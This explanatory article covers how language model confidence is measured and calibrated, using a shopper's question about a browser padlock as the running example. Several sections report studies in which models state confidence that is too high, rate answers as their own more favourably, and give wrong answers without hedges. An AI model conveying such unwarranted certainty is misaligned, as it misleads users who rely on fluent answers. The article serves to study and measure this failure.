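# Confidence and Explanation in Language Model Answers, with Security Advice as the Test Case

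## How a language model produces an answer, and two things the answer does not show

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, following patterns in the very large body of text its developers trained it on. ChatGPT, Gemini and similar services let people use such models through a chat window. People ask them all kinds of questions, including many about computer security, such as whether an email is a scam, how to protect an account, or whether a newly reported software flaw affects their company. A security answer is a model's reply to a question about protecting accounts, devices, data or software, or about judging a threat to them.

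A language model usually replies in a few fluent sentences, which seldom give a usable idea of how likely they are to be wrong and don't record how the model produced them. One line of research therefore measures how confident a model is and whether it is more often right when it is more confident. Another tries to establish why a model gave one answer rather than another. Both are relevant to the practical danger of over-reliance. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than 100 independent experts warn of this danger, in which users trust incorrect output because it is fluent and confident. More precisely, over-reliance means accepting an answer that one would have rejected had one known how likely it was to be wrong.

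Take a question that a shopper might type: "The site shows a padlock. Is it safe to enter my card number?"

### From question to text

Software first cuts the shopper's question into tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at between 50,000 and 200,000 different tokens. The model takes the tokens it has so far, which together form its context, and computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary: high for tokens that would plausibly come next, low for the rest. A standard formula, softmax, turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities that add up to one:

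$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The $T$ stands for temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more lopsided when it is low and more even when it is high. In a simplified case, only three tokens could open the reply to the shopper: "Yes", "Not" (as in "Not necessarily") and "It". Their scores here are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, taken from an example in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) about a dog chasing a cat, a ball or a car. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. At 0.5, "Yes" rises to 0.86 (the paper's rougher figure is 0.90), and at 2 it falls to 0.50.

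A decoder then selects one token. It can always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random drawing at a temperature of 1, about one in four shoppers who asked the same model the same question would get a reply that begins with "Not".

The model adds the selected token to the context and runs the computation again to choose the next one. An early token can greatly affect the answer, because everything after "Yes" has to continue a text that begins with "Yes". Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe this effect in systems that act as well as write, where one sampled token can lead to a different search query or a different change to a program. They also calculate that with 50,000 tokens available at each step, there are about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so nobody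 can list every possible answer with its probability.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step, does not always produce the most likely reply. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.5, followed by one of five equally likely continuations, or "Not" with probability 0.4, followed by one particular continuation 90% of the time. Greedy decoding would begin with "Yes", although each "Yes" reply has a probability of only 0.10 and the leading "Not" reply has 0.36. But if the five "Yes" replies all express the same claim, that claim has a total probability of 0.5 and is more likely than the claim in the leading "Not" reply. The probability of a particular wording is therefore a poor substitute for the probability of the claim it expresses. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable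 and Responsible Foundation Models*, illustrate this with "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", which give the same answer in different token sequences.

The scores come from training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, when its predictions are wrong. The resulting model continues text plausibly. Plausible text is often true, but the training objective rewards only plausibility, and Yang and colleagues count this mismatch among the sources of error. Post-training then shapes how the model answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three methods: further training on selected examples, rewards for outputs that people prefer, and automatic rewards on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can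 check the result. Companies keep most details of their training data private, as Barolo notes, so an outsider usually cannot look up which documents a model's information about padlocks came from.

Many current models also write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. They generate this text token by token, as they do the answer, which then continues from it. Chat services may add web search, which puts pages into the context that were not in the training data. Search can make an answer more current, but it can also make the answer vary more between runs. Hydari and Iqbal explain that an operator who fixes the random draws can often make a run repeatable, but cannot keep a live web page from changing between runs.

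### What the padlock shows

The padlock means that the browser and the site are using HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic and protects it from tampering in transit. Someone listening in on a café's wireless network cannot read a card number sent to the site. The padlock does not show who runs the site. A thief can use HTTPS too, and the encryption does not stop the thief from reading a card number entered there.

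Military Consumer, a US government advice site, advises shoppers to pay only on sites whose address starts with "https", but not to take the encryption as proof that the shop is genuine. It also recommends typing the shop's address instead of following a link, and paying by credit card, which gives the buyer more protection if something goes wrong.

Most people read more into the icon than this. *It builds trust with the customers*, a Google study by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark (2022), surveyed 1,880 Chrome users in the United States about its meaning. 74% chose "the website is secure", 51% expected it to be safe to enter data, and only 11% expected a secure connection and nothing else. The researchers also showed a mock-up of an unfamiliar shop. When it displayed a padlock, 89% of the people who mentioned the icon when explaining their judgement would probably have continued with the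 order, compared with 63% of those who did not mention it. The researchers acknowledge that people may pay more attention to a padlock in a survey than when shopping, but that would not easily explain why so many misunderstood what it means.

A flatly wrong reply to the shopper would repeat the false claim: "Yes. The padlock means the site is secure, so you can enter your card details." A suitably qualified reply might be: "The padlock alone doesn't make it safe to enter your card details. It shows that your connection is encrypted, but fraudulent shops have padlocks too. I can't tell which site you are on, so I'd check the address and the seller before paying."

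### How likely to be wrong, and what produced it

A reader who knows what HTTPS does can tell the two replies apart, but the shopper asked because she did not know. She has only the wording to go by, and it does not show how likely the reply is to be wrong or what produced it.

Internal confidence and expressed confidence can both provide evidence of how likely an answer is to be wrong. Internal confidence is how strongly the model favours an answer, which researchers estimate from the model's probabilities, its internal activity or the agreement between repeated answers. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds, or the degree of certainty the model gives when asked. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". The wrong padlock reply contains no hedge, and it would read the same whether its opening "Yes" had a probability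 of 0.99 or 0.51. The careful tone of the qualified reply is no better as evidence of internal confidence, because post-training could have made caution the usual style for any question about money.

Confidence of either kind helps the shopper only if it reflects accuracy. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration describes a batch of answers, like a season of weather forecasts, so a single reply about a padlock cannot be well or badly calibrated.

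A faithful explanation names what actually produced the answer. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it sounds reasonable, without being faithful. If the shopper asks why the answer was yes, the model may write that HTTPS protects payment data. This is true and relevant, but it may have played no part in producing the "Yes".

A bank can measure how well calibrated its assistant is without learning what the assistant's answers are based on. If the bank logs 1,000 answers the assistant gave at 80% confidence, has experts grade them, and finds 800 correct, then the assistant is well calibrated at that level, and the bank can decide sensibly how many such answers need a human check. But the bank still doesn't know whether the assistant drew on current guidance, an old blog post or some quirk in the phrasing of the questions.

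Conversely, an answer can be wrong even when we know what produced it. The website of the US Federal Trade Commission, the FTC, carries a banner with the sentence "The https:// ensures that you are connecting to the official website", which does little harm on a government page. Suppose a search tool puts this banner into the model's context and the shopper gets a flat "Yes". An engineer deletes the banner, reruns the question many times, and now almost always gets "Not on the padlock alone". The engineer has a good account of what produced the wrong answer, but it helps the shopper only if somebody also knows that a sentence about official websites does not apply to shops.

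### Missing knowledge, an unclear question, a changed world

A model can be unsure, or ought to be, for reasons that call for different remedies. The simplest reason is missing knowledge, where more information would help. For example, the training data may have contained nothing about the shop in question, or too little about some payment service. Yang and colleagues call this kind of doubt epistemic uncertainty.

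A question can also be unclear, and a model that knew every relevant fact about web security would still face that problem. The shopper doesn't name the site, and "safe" could mean safe from eavesdroppers, which the padlock does indicate, or safe from a dishonest seller. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example in which an owner reports that a vet prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without stating its weight. The sensible response is to ask for the weight. Surveys often classify ambiguity as aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty, like that of a fair coin toss. The label fits badly here because one follow-up question would remove the doubt.

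*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) usefully describes the mistake a model makes when it answers anyway as answering a different question from the one the user meant. "Yes", for example, is a good reply to "Is my connection to this site encrypted?"

The alternative to guessing is abstention, which means declining to answer or asking for the missing information. Researchers often define it more broadly. Kirichenko and colleagues also count replies that voice caveats or answer only part of the question, and the grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly base the grade on whether a reply has "sufficiently" expressed caveats or uncertainty. By that standard, the qualified padlock reply might well count as an abstention, even though it gives the shopper something to do. Abstention rates from different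 studies are comparable only when the studies define abstention the same way.

An answer can also be wrong because the world has changed since the model was trained. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date when its developers stopped collecting data. Barolo gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025 with a cutoff of September 30, 2024, more than ten months earlier. Yang and colleagues imagine asking a model trained before 2023 which team the footballer Lionel Messi plays for; it may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. Outdated facts are the hardest errors to detect from the model's own signals. A gap in the training data may show up as scattered probabilities or as answers that vary between attempts, but an outdated fact that was widespread in the data can produce high internal confidence and the same wrong answer every time.

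The padlock question has aged in this way. According to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*, Chrome replaced the padlock from version 117 with a neutral "tune" icon, which people associate with settings. A shopper who reports a padlock today may be using another browser or an old version of Chrome. She may also be looking at a picture of a padlock that the site's owner put on the page, which does not even show that the connection is encrypted. A really good reply might start with a question about where the padlock is on the screen.

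### Why security is a hard test

Experts once routinely advised people to "look for the lock". The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The HTTPS Designation Might Not Protect You After All* called this advice a little less reliable than before, at a time when about 49% of known phishing sites (sites that trick people into handing over passwords or card details) displayed a padlock. In 2019, the FBI's notice *Cyber Actors Exploit 'Secure' Websites In Phishing Campaigns* told the public not to trust a website just because it has a lock icon. By the time Google announced that it would remove the icon, nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS, according to the company's statement in HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*. Nobody corrected the older pages, so a model that learned from web text may have learned both the old advice and the new. Most developers do not publish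 their training data, so outsiders can rarely check which advice is more common in it.

Criminals deliberately undermined this advice. In the same 2019 notice, the FBI said that security training had taught people to look for the lock and that criminals were counting on the resulting trust. Security differs in this way from most of the subjects on which researchers test language models. Once enough people rely on a sign of safety, criminals have a reason to fake it, but a fact such as the capital of Rwanda doesn't change because people have learned it. In September 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were imitating the website of its Internet Crime Complaint Center, often by slightly altering the address. A model gives sound advice when it tells a fraud victim to report the crime there, but the victim could still enter a bank account number on a fake copy of the site.

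Feedback is also poor. A shopper who follows the flat "Yes" on a fraudulent site may see a strange charge months later, with nothing to connect it to the padlock or the model. On an honest site nothing bad happens, so the wrong rule seems to work. Experience therefore usually won't correct the user, and the people running the model may never learn of the failure. But calibration depends on knowing which answers were right. For security answers, that knowledge has to come mostly from experts who grade the text of the reply against the threats present when the user would act on it.

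## Measuring how sure a model is

Expert grades show how often a model is right. To test whether it is right more often when it is more confident, researchers also need a measure of its confidence in each answer. The model computes probabilities only for tokens, but a claim can span many tokens and be worded in many ways, so researchers estimate internal confidence indirectly. The four usual estimates differ in how much computation they need and which mistakes they miss.

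### Token probability

The estimate that needs the least extra computation uses probabilities the model has already computed. Suppose an examiner turns the padlock question into multiple choice: "Does a padlock show that a shop is honest? A: yes. B: no." The whole answer is a single token, and if the model gives B a probability of 0.83, its confidence in B is 0.83. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out that these probabilities are often well calibrated in base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training.

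Confidence is harder to measure when the model answers in free text. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 20-token reply with 0.9 at every step has a probability of 0.12, and a 40-token reply only 0.015, even if both make the same claim. Averaging over the tokens removes the penalty for length, but it still mixes doubt about the wording with doubt about the meaning. Chat models also often open with "Certainly" or "Sure". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) notes that the probability of that first word is a poor guide to accuracy.

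Chain of thought also spoils the estimate, because once the reasoning text contains "so the answer is B", the model will probably give B a very high probability, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they had planned to score token probabilities against the correct answers.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

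In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic avoided the problem of wording by asking the model a second question. The model first proposes an answer. A new prompt then gives it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true. The researchers called the probability the model assigns to the token "true" P(True). Measuring it takes one short extra query. The method gave encouraging results on a range of tasks, and better results when the prompt also included many of the model's own attempts. The team also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. This ability carried over partly to new kinds of task, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

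The weakness of P(True) is that the model grades its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) the same answers twice, once as the model's own message and once as the user's. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. With GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI, the difference was 7.6 points. The researchers tested all four options of each question, including ones the model would not have picked, so putting an answer in the model's own message was enough to raise its score. Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but when the answers were in the model's own messages, the average total was at least 198% under every method of asking they tried.

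### Semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar turned this into a measure called semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues took it up again in a widely cited paper of 2024. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: sample several answers, group them by meaning, and compute how spread out the groups are. If a share $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the simplest version of the formula is

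$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

Suppose the shopper's question goes to a model ten times. Seven replies mean "the padlock alone doesn't make it safe", two mean "yes, it's safe", and one means "only if the padlock is green". The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

The unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. Ten replies with ten different meanings would give the maximum, $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which is 0.35 in this example.

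The grouping uses entailment, putting two replies together if each implies the other. "The padlock shows that your connection is encrypted, but not who runs the shop" implies "The padlock shows that your connection is encrypted", but the second does not imply the first, so a strict test separates them. That is sensible here, because the shopper needs the information that the second reply leaves out. The test works less well on longer replies, because two paragraphs of sound advice that mention different precautions do not imply each other and would count as disagreement. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) handles this by testing one claim at a time, sorting 25 repeated answers into those that support the claim, contradict it or do neither.

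A second model usually groups the answers, and it makes mistakes. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), automatic grouping by entailment scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on measures where 1 means perfect agreement with a human annotator. The method also takes a lot of compute, which *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to reduce. Generating ten answers takes ten times as much compute as generating one, and checking every pair in both directions takes another 90 comparisons. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, which is to compare each new answer with one answer from each existing group.

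Entropy has a serious weakness, which is that it can't detect a mistake the model repeats. If all ten replies tell the shopper that the padlock makes the site safe, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0, just as it would be for ten correct replies. *Semantic Energy* (2025) makes this objection and adds that language models readily repeat the same wrong answer. A low temperature makes the problem worse, since greedy decoding would give nearly identical replies even when the probabilities behind them were almost even. The entropy of the 7–2–1 split would also still be 0.80 if the seven replies were the wrong ones.

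### Probes on internal activity

While a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called its hidden state. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, in the simplest case by computing a weighted sum of them. To train a probe for semantic entropy, researchers run the full procedure on many questions, store the hidden state for each, and fit the weights so that the sum predicts the entropy. *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains that the trained probe then needs only one pass through the model for a new question, instead of repeated answers.

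Probes therefore take little compute to run once the training data exists, but they require access to the model's internals, which companies do not give to customers of their closed models. Semantic entropy is zero when a model makes the same mistake consistently, so even a probe that predicted it perfectly would miss those mistakes. Researchers can train a probe on graded answers instead, but then they need the grades, and they have to check that the probe still works on subjects outside its training data, since P(IK) was poorly calibrated on new tasks. For example, a probe trained on trivia questions may be of little use for questions about phishing.

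### Scoring the estimates

Researchers can compare any confidence estimate with graded answers to measure its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the level of confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. Discrimination is how well the estimate ranks right answers above wrong ones.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_m$ in it:

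$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

For example, a security assistant might give 100 answers at 90% confidence and get 70 right, and give another 100 at 60% confidence and get 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. Each bin holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by bin size, is $0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.125$, or 12.5 percentage points.

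The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in an answer and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The assistant scored 0.25, the same as if it had put 50% on every answer. A model gets its best expected score by reporting its confidence honestly. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, and a stated 90% gives 0.25. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score for this reason to test the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a baseline of random guessing with calibrated confidence.

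The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. AUROC needs only an ordering, so it also works for semantic entropy, which is not a probability and has no calibration of its own. (Nakkiran and colleagues get a probability out of repeated answers by using the share of the largest group, which is 0.7 in the padlock example.)

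A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose it gives 100 security answers, all at 70% confidence, and 70 are right. Its ECE is 0, but because every answer has the same confidence, its AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence can't help anyone find the 30 mistakes. Averaging across subjects can also hide a weak one. If 48 of 50 password answers were right but only 22 of 50 phishing answers were, the ECE would still be 0, even though more than half the phishing answers were wrong.

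A model can also be badly calibrated and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, it might give 95% confidence to every right answer and 85% to every wrong one. Anyone who discovered this pattern could discard every answer below 90% and be left with no mistakes.

| Graded answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 90% (70 right), 100 at 60% (55 right) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
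| 100 at 70% (70 right) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 70 right answers at 95%, 30 wrong ones at 85% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The last two batches have nearly the same Brier score because it combines calibration and discrimination in one number. A study that reports only one of these measures does not show whether its confidence signal would help someone decide which answers to check.

### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

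Repetition cannot expose an error that a model makes every time, but a different model may not make it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, most of them at MIT or the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, built a measure on this idea. It starts from a similarity score $s$ between two replies, which is high when they mean the same. For $n$ replies $r$ from the model under test and $n$ replies $r^{(i)}$ from each of $m$ comparison models,

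$$U_{\text{self}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad U_{\text{total}} = 1 - \frac{1}{m\,n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j^{(i)})$$

$U_{\text{self}}$ is the model's disagreement with itself, and $U_{\text{total}}$ is its disagreement with the other models. The difference, $U_{\text{total}} - U_{\text{self}}$, is the disagreement that self-checking misses. For example, suppose a model always tells the shopper "Yes", as does one of four comparison models, while the other three always say "No". Similarity is 1 if two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. The model never disagrees with itself, so $U_{\text{self}}$ is 0. Its average similarity to the others is 0.25, so $U_{\text{total}}$ is 0.75.

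The researchers tested five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on ten tasks. They compared two replies from each of the five models with ten replies from one model, so the total number of replies was the same. The combined measure had a higher average AUROC on every task. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, wrong answers also drew clearly more disagreement from other models than right ones did. Semantic entropy is worst at finding these mistakes. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

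The method assumes that models fail in different ways. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that models trained on similar data may share an error, in which case their measure understates uncertainty. They also found smaller gains on questions with many acceptable answers, since two good replies can simply be different. Both limits matter for security advice. Of their tests, the closest to the padlock question is TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain 20% of answers there, the rest were 73.0% accurate under the combined measure and 75.0% under self-agreement alone, although the combined measure did better when averaged over all cut-offs. They attribute the limited gains on TruthfulQA to the variety of valid answers. Shared misconceptions could also contribute, since five models that all learned "look for the lock" from the same old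 web pages would agree with one another.

### Eleven models on easy and hard tests

The estimates so far measure the confidence behind an answer. Michael and colleagues instead asked models to state their confidence, so their study measures expressed confidence. They preregistered the study, committing to their planned analyses beforehand, and they list where they departed from the plan. They gave 11 models, five of them marketed as reasoning models, six sets of questions: true-or-false trivia, science, logic puzzles from a law school admission test, reading comprehension, spotting made-up answers, and predicting how long a person will live. For each answer, the model had to give a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer was right.

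Average confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, so the models were overconfident by 9 points overall. But they were generally underconfident on the science and reading questions, where most models got over 90% right. On the logic puzzles, GPT-4o's average confidence was 86%, but it got only 36% right. Difficulty depends on the model, though. GPT-o3, a reasoning model, got 97% of the same puzzles right with an average confidence of 82%.

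These sets differ in much besides difficulty, so the researchers designed the lifespan task, LifeEval, to vary only difficulty. A model is told, for example, that an American man has reached 25. It guesses his age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US actuarial tables supply the real probability. Average confidence was 34.2% for the 1-year margin, where the real probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year margin, where the real probability was 92.0%. Confidence rose by 46 percentage points from the 1-year margin to the 20-year margin, much less than the 82-point rise in the real probability.

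People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute it to noise in confidence, which follows accuracy only loosely and so stays too high when a task gets harder and too low when it gets easier. On LifeEval, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, against 0.48 for the other models. Some of this advantage may come from memory, since the researchers found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had drawn on the actuarial tables in about 71% of their replies. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers left out every reply with signs of such knowledge.

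Some details of the design limit what we can conclude from the 9 points. The researchers dropped 54 replies in which a model answered "maybe" or "I'm not sure", and kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the logic set from 230 questions to 86. In the test on made-up answers, they told the models that the answer was their own, which may have raised the models' confidence, judging by the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025. The hard-easy pattern is more likely to carry over to newer models than the exact figure, because any loose link between confidence and accuracy will produce the pattern. It means that stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful to users.

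### What post-training does to calibration

Chat models have all been through post-training, and there is good evidence that it damages calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models from Meta, Google and Alibaba before and after post-training, again on MMLU. Average ECE rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 after post-training, and to 0.22 when the researchers also used the chat format in which people normally use these models. Accuracy rose too, by about 5 points in all. The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, whose accuracy rose from 49% to 58% while its ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.42. These ECE figures cover the confidence in all four options of each question, so they aren't comparable with an ECE based only on the chosen answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 for the same pattern.

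Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration on free-text answers. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the largest group's share of the answers matched how often that group's answer was correct. In more than 650 experiments, base models that answered briefly or in a full sentence were nearly always well calibrated. Many post-trained models were poorly calibrated, and typically overconfident.

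Their explanation starts from the pre-training objective. If a base model's leading answers to a set of questions each have a probability of 70% but are right only 60% of the time, moving some probability away from those answers would improve the model's predictions of its training text. Training therefore tends to make that correction, provided the model can predict from the question how its answers will divide. Training by reward lacks this pressure and favours certainty instead. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, a model whose best answer is right 70% of the time earns 0.70 points on average by always giving it. If it gave that answer only 70% of the time, and the one alternative that might be right the other 30% of the time, it would earn an average of $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$ points.

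Chain of thought can worsen calibration even in a base model, because the model often cannot predict its answer before working through the problem. On mathematics questions, the model was underconfident. Its answers varied widely across repeated attempts, but the most common answer was nearly always right.

It is less clear which part of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model and found that the version trained only on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version then also trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones did not. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that training on examples alone visibly leads to overconfidence on MMLU. The two papers used different models, training data and measures of confidence, so both results may be correct. The evidence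 that training by reward harms calibration is more consistent. MIT News reports an experiment in which standard reinforcement learning made a 7-billion-parameter model worse calibrated than its base version, and quotes Isha Puri, one of the researchers, as saying that models become "more capable and more overconfident at the same time". Most of these before-and-after comparisons use open-weight models, because companies rarely release the base versions of their leading products.

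### What a chat user can see

People using a chat window can see hardly any of this, because the window normally shows no token probabilities. Programmers who connect to a model directly sometimes get them. Michael and colleagues could see only the five most likely tokens at each step for GPT-4o, and got nothing usable for GPT-o3 or the DeepSeek models. Probes require access to the model's internals.

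A user can imitate P(True) by asking "Is that correct?", but the model replies with a sentence or a percentage, which is expressed confidence. The model is also judging an answer that appears as its own message. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the answer as part of the user's message instead. In a chat window, the user would open a new conversation and paste in the question and the answer.

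Users can also approximate semantic entropy by hand, by asking the same question in several new conversations and comparing the meanings of the answers. If they repeat the question in one conversation, the first answer becomes part of the context for the second. A few repeats can easily miss real variation in the answers. If a model gives the shopper three different answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, three conversations will all produce the same answer about 35% of the time, and five will do so about 17% of the time. If the service searches the web, answers may also differ because the pages it used were different.

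The cross-model check is the easiest for the shopper to use. Kimia Hamidieh, the lead author, explains in MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that an answer ChatGPT gives repeatedly is not necessarily correct, and that a different answer from Claude or Gemini gives a sense of the uncertainty. If the models disagree, at least one answer is wrong or incomplete, or the shopper's question was unclear. Agreement is less informative, since all the models may have learned the same outdated advice.

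## Doubt in words: hedges and stated confidence

Chat users rarely see a model's probabilities, but the model can express doubt in words. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* warns that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

### Six kinds of reply to the shopper

A model could answer the padlock question in any of these ways:

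| Kind of wording | Possible reply | What it conveys about the risk of error |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on a claim | "That padlock is probably your browser's, which would mean the connection is encrypted." | One particular claim may be wrong |
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Always take care online." | Nothing specific to this answer |
| Plain assertion | "The padlock means the site is secure." | No doubt expressed |
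| Assertive marker | "The padlock definitely means the site is secure." | Doubt explicitly ruled out |
| Request for clarification | "Is the padlock in the address bar or on the page itself?" | The answer depends on a missing fact |
| Refusal | "I can't say whether a website is safe." | No claim to rely on or check |

The hedge is about whose icon it is, which the shopper can find out by looking at the address bar. The disclaimer could appear under any answer, right or wrong, so it can't help her decide whether to trust this one.

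Hedges are harder to count than they appear in the table, because the same words have other uses. In "fraudulent shops may have padlocks too", "may" means that some of them do, and a model could be certain of that. A reply can also advise caution without expressing doubt about its own claims, though a reader can easily confuse the two. For example, "Fraudulent shops have padlocks too, so check the seller before paying" is a plain assertion followed by advice.

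*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) criticises earlier studies for mixing hedges with numerical scores while treating abstention as a separate problem. It compares all three using short stories, some of which contain enough evidence to answer a yes-or-no question and some of which don't. When a story doesn't contain enough evidence, a model can indicate this by writing "might" instead of "is", answering "I don't know", or choosing a low number on a scale from 1 to 5.

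### Doubt offered unasked

Most people don't ask a model how sure it is, so they depend on the hedges it adds unasked. Earlier studies, including one by Zhou and colleagues in 2024, found that models seldom express uncertainty. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the hedges models do produce appear in their incorrect answers. The preregistered study covered five open-weight models: Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and the older Gemma 3 27B.

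Each model answered 142 factual questions in a complete form and an underspecified form. Both forms of a question had the same correct answer. For example, one complete question was which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and its underspecified form was "Of which tribe was this chief?" The shopper's question is also underspecified, because she doesn't name the site.

Two of the researchers graded the answers and sorted their wording into three levels. They counted "I think" and "might" as hedged and "definitely" as assertive. The middle level, "qualified", included words like "likely" and "generally" and every plain statement.

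Of the wrong answers, 75.3% had no hedge. Very few of them were emphatic: 2.1% of wrong answers were assertive and 73.2% fell in the middle level. The typical mistake was an ordinary sentence. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge did carry some information, but not much. For a signal that is either present or absent, AUROC is one half plus half the difference between the two rates:

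$$0.5 + \frac{0.247 - 0.111}{2} \approx 0.57$$

Using all three levels of wording, the researchers got 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. They would have got 0.85 if the models had hedged 80% of their wrong answers and 10% of their right ones.

The percentages correspond to roughly 1,170 attempted answers, of which about 520 were wrong and about 200 had a hedge. Someone who checked only the hedged answers would have found about 128 mistakes, compared with about 89 from checking 200 answers at random. They would still have missed about 390. Gemma 4 31B left 60.8% of its wrong answers unhedged, while Nemotron 3 Super left 82.5% unhedged.

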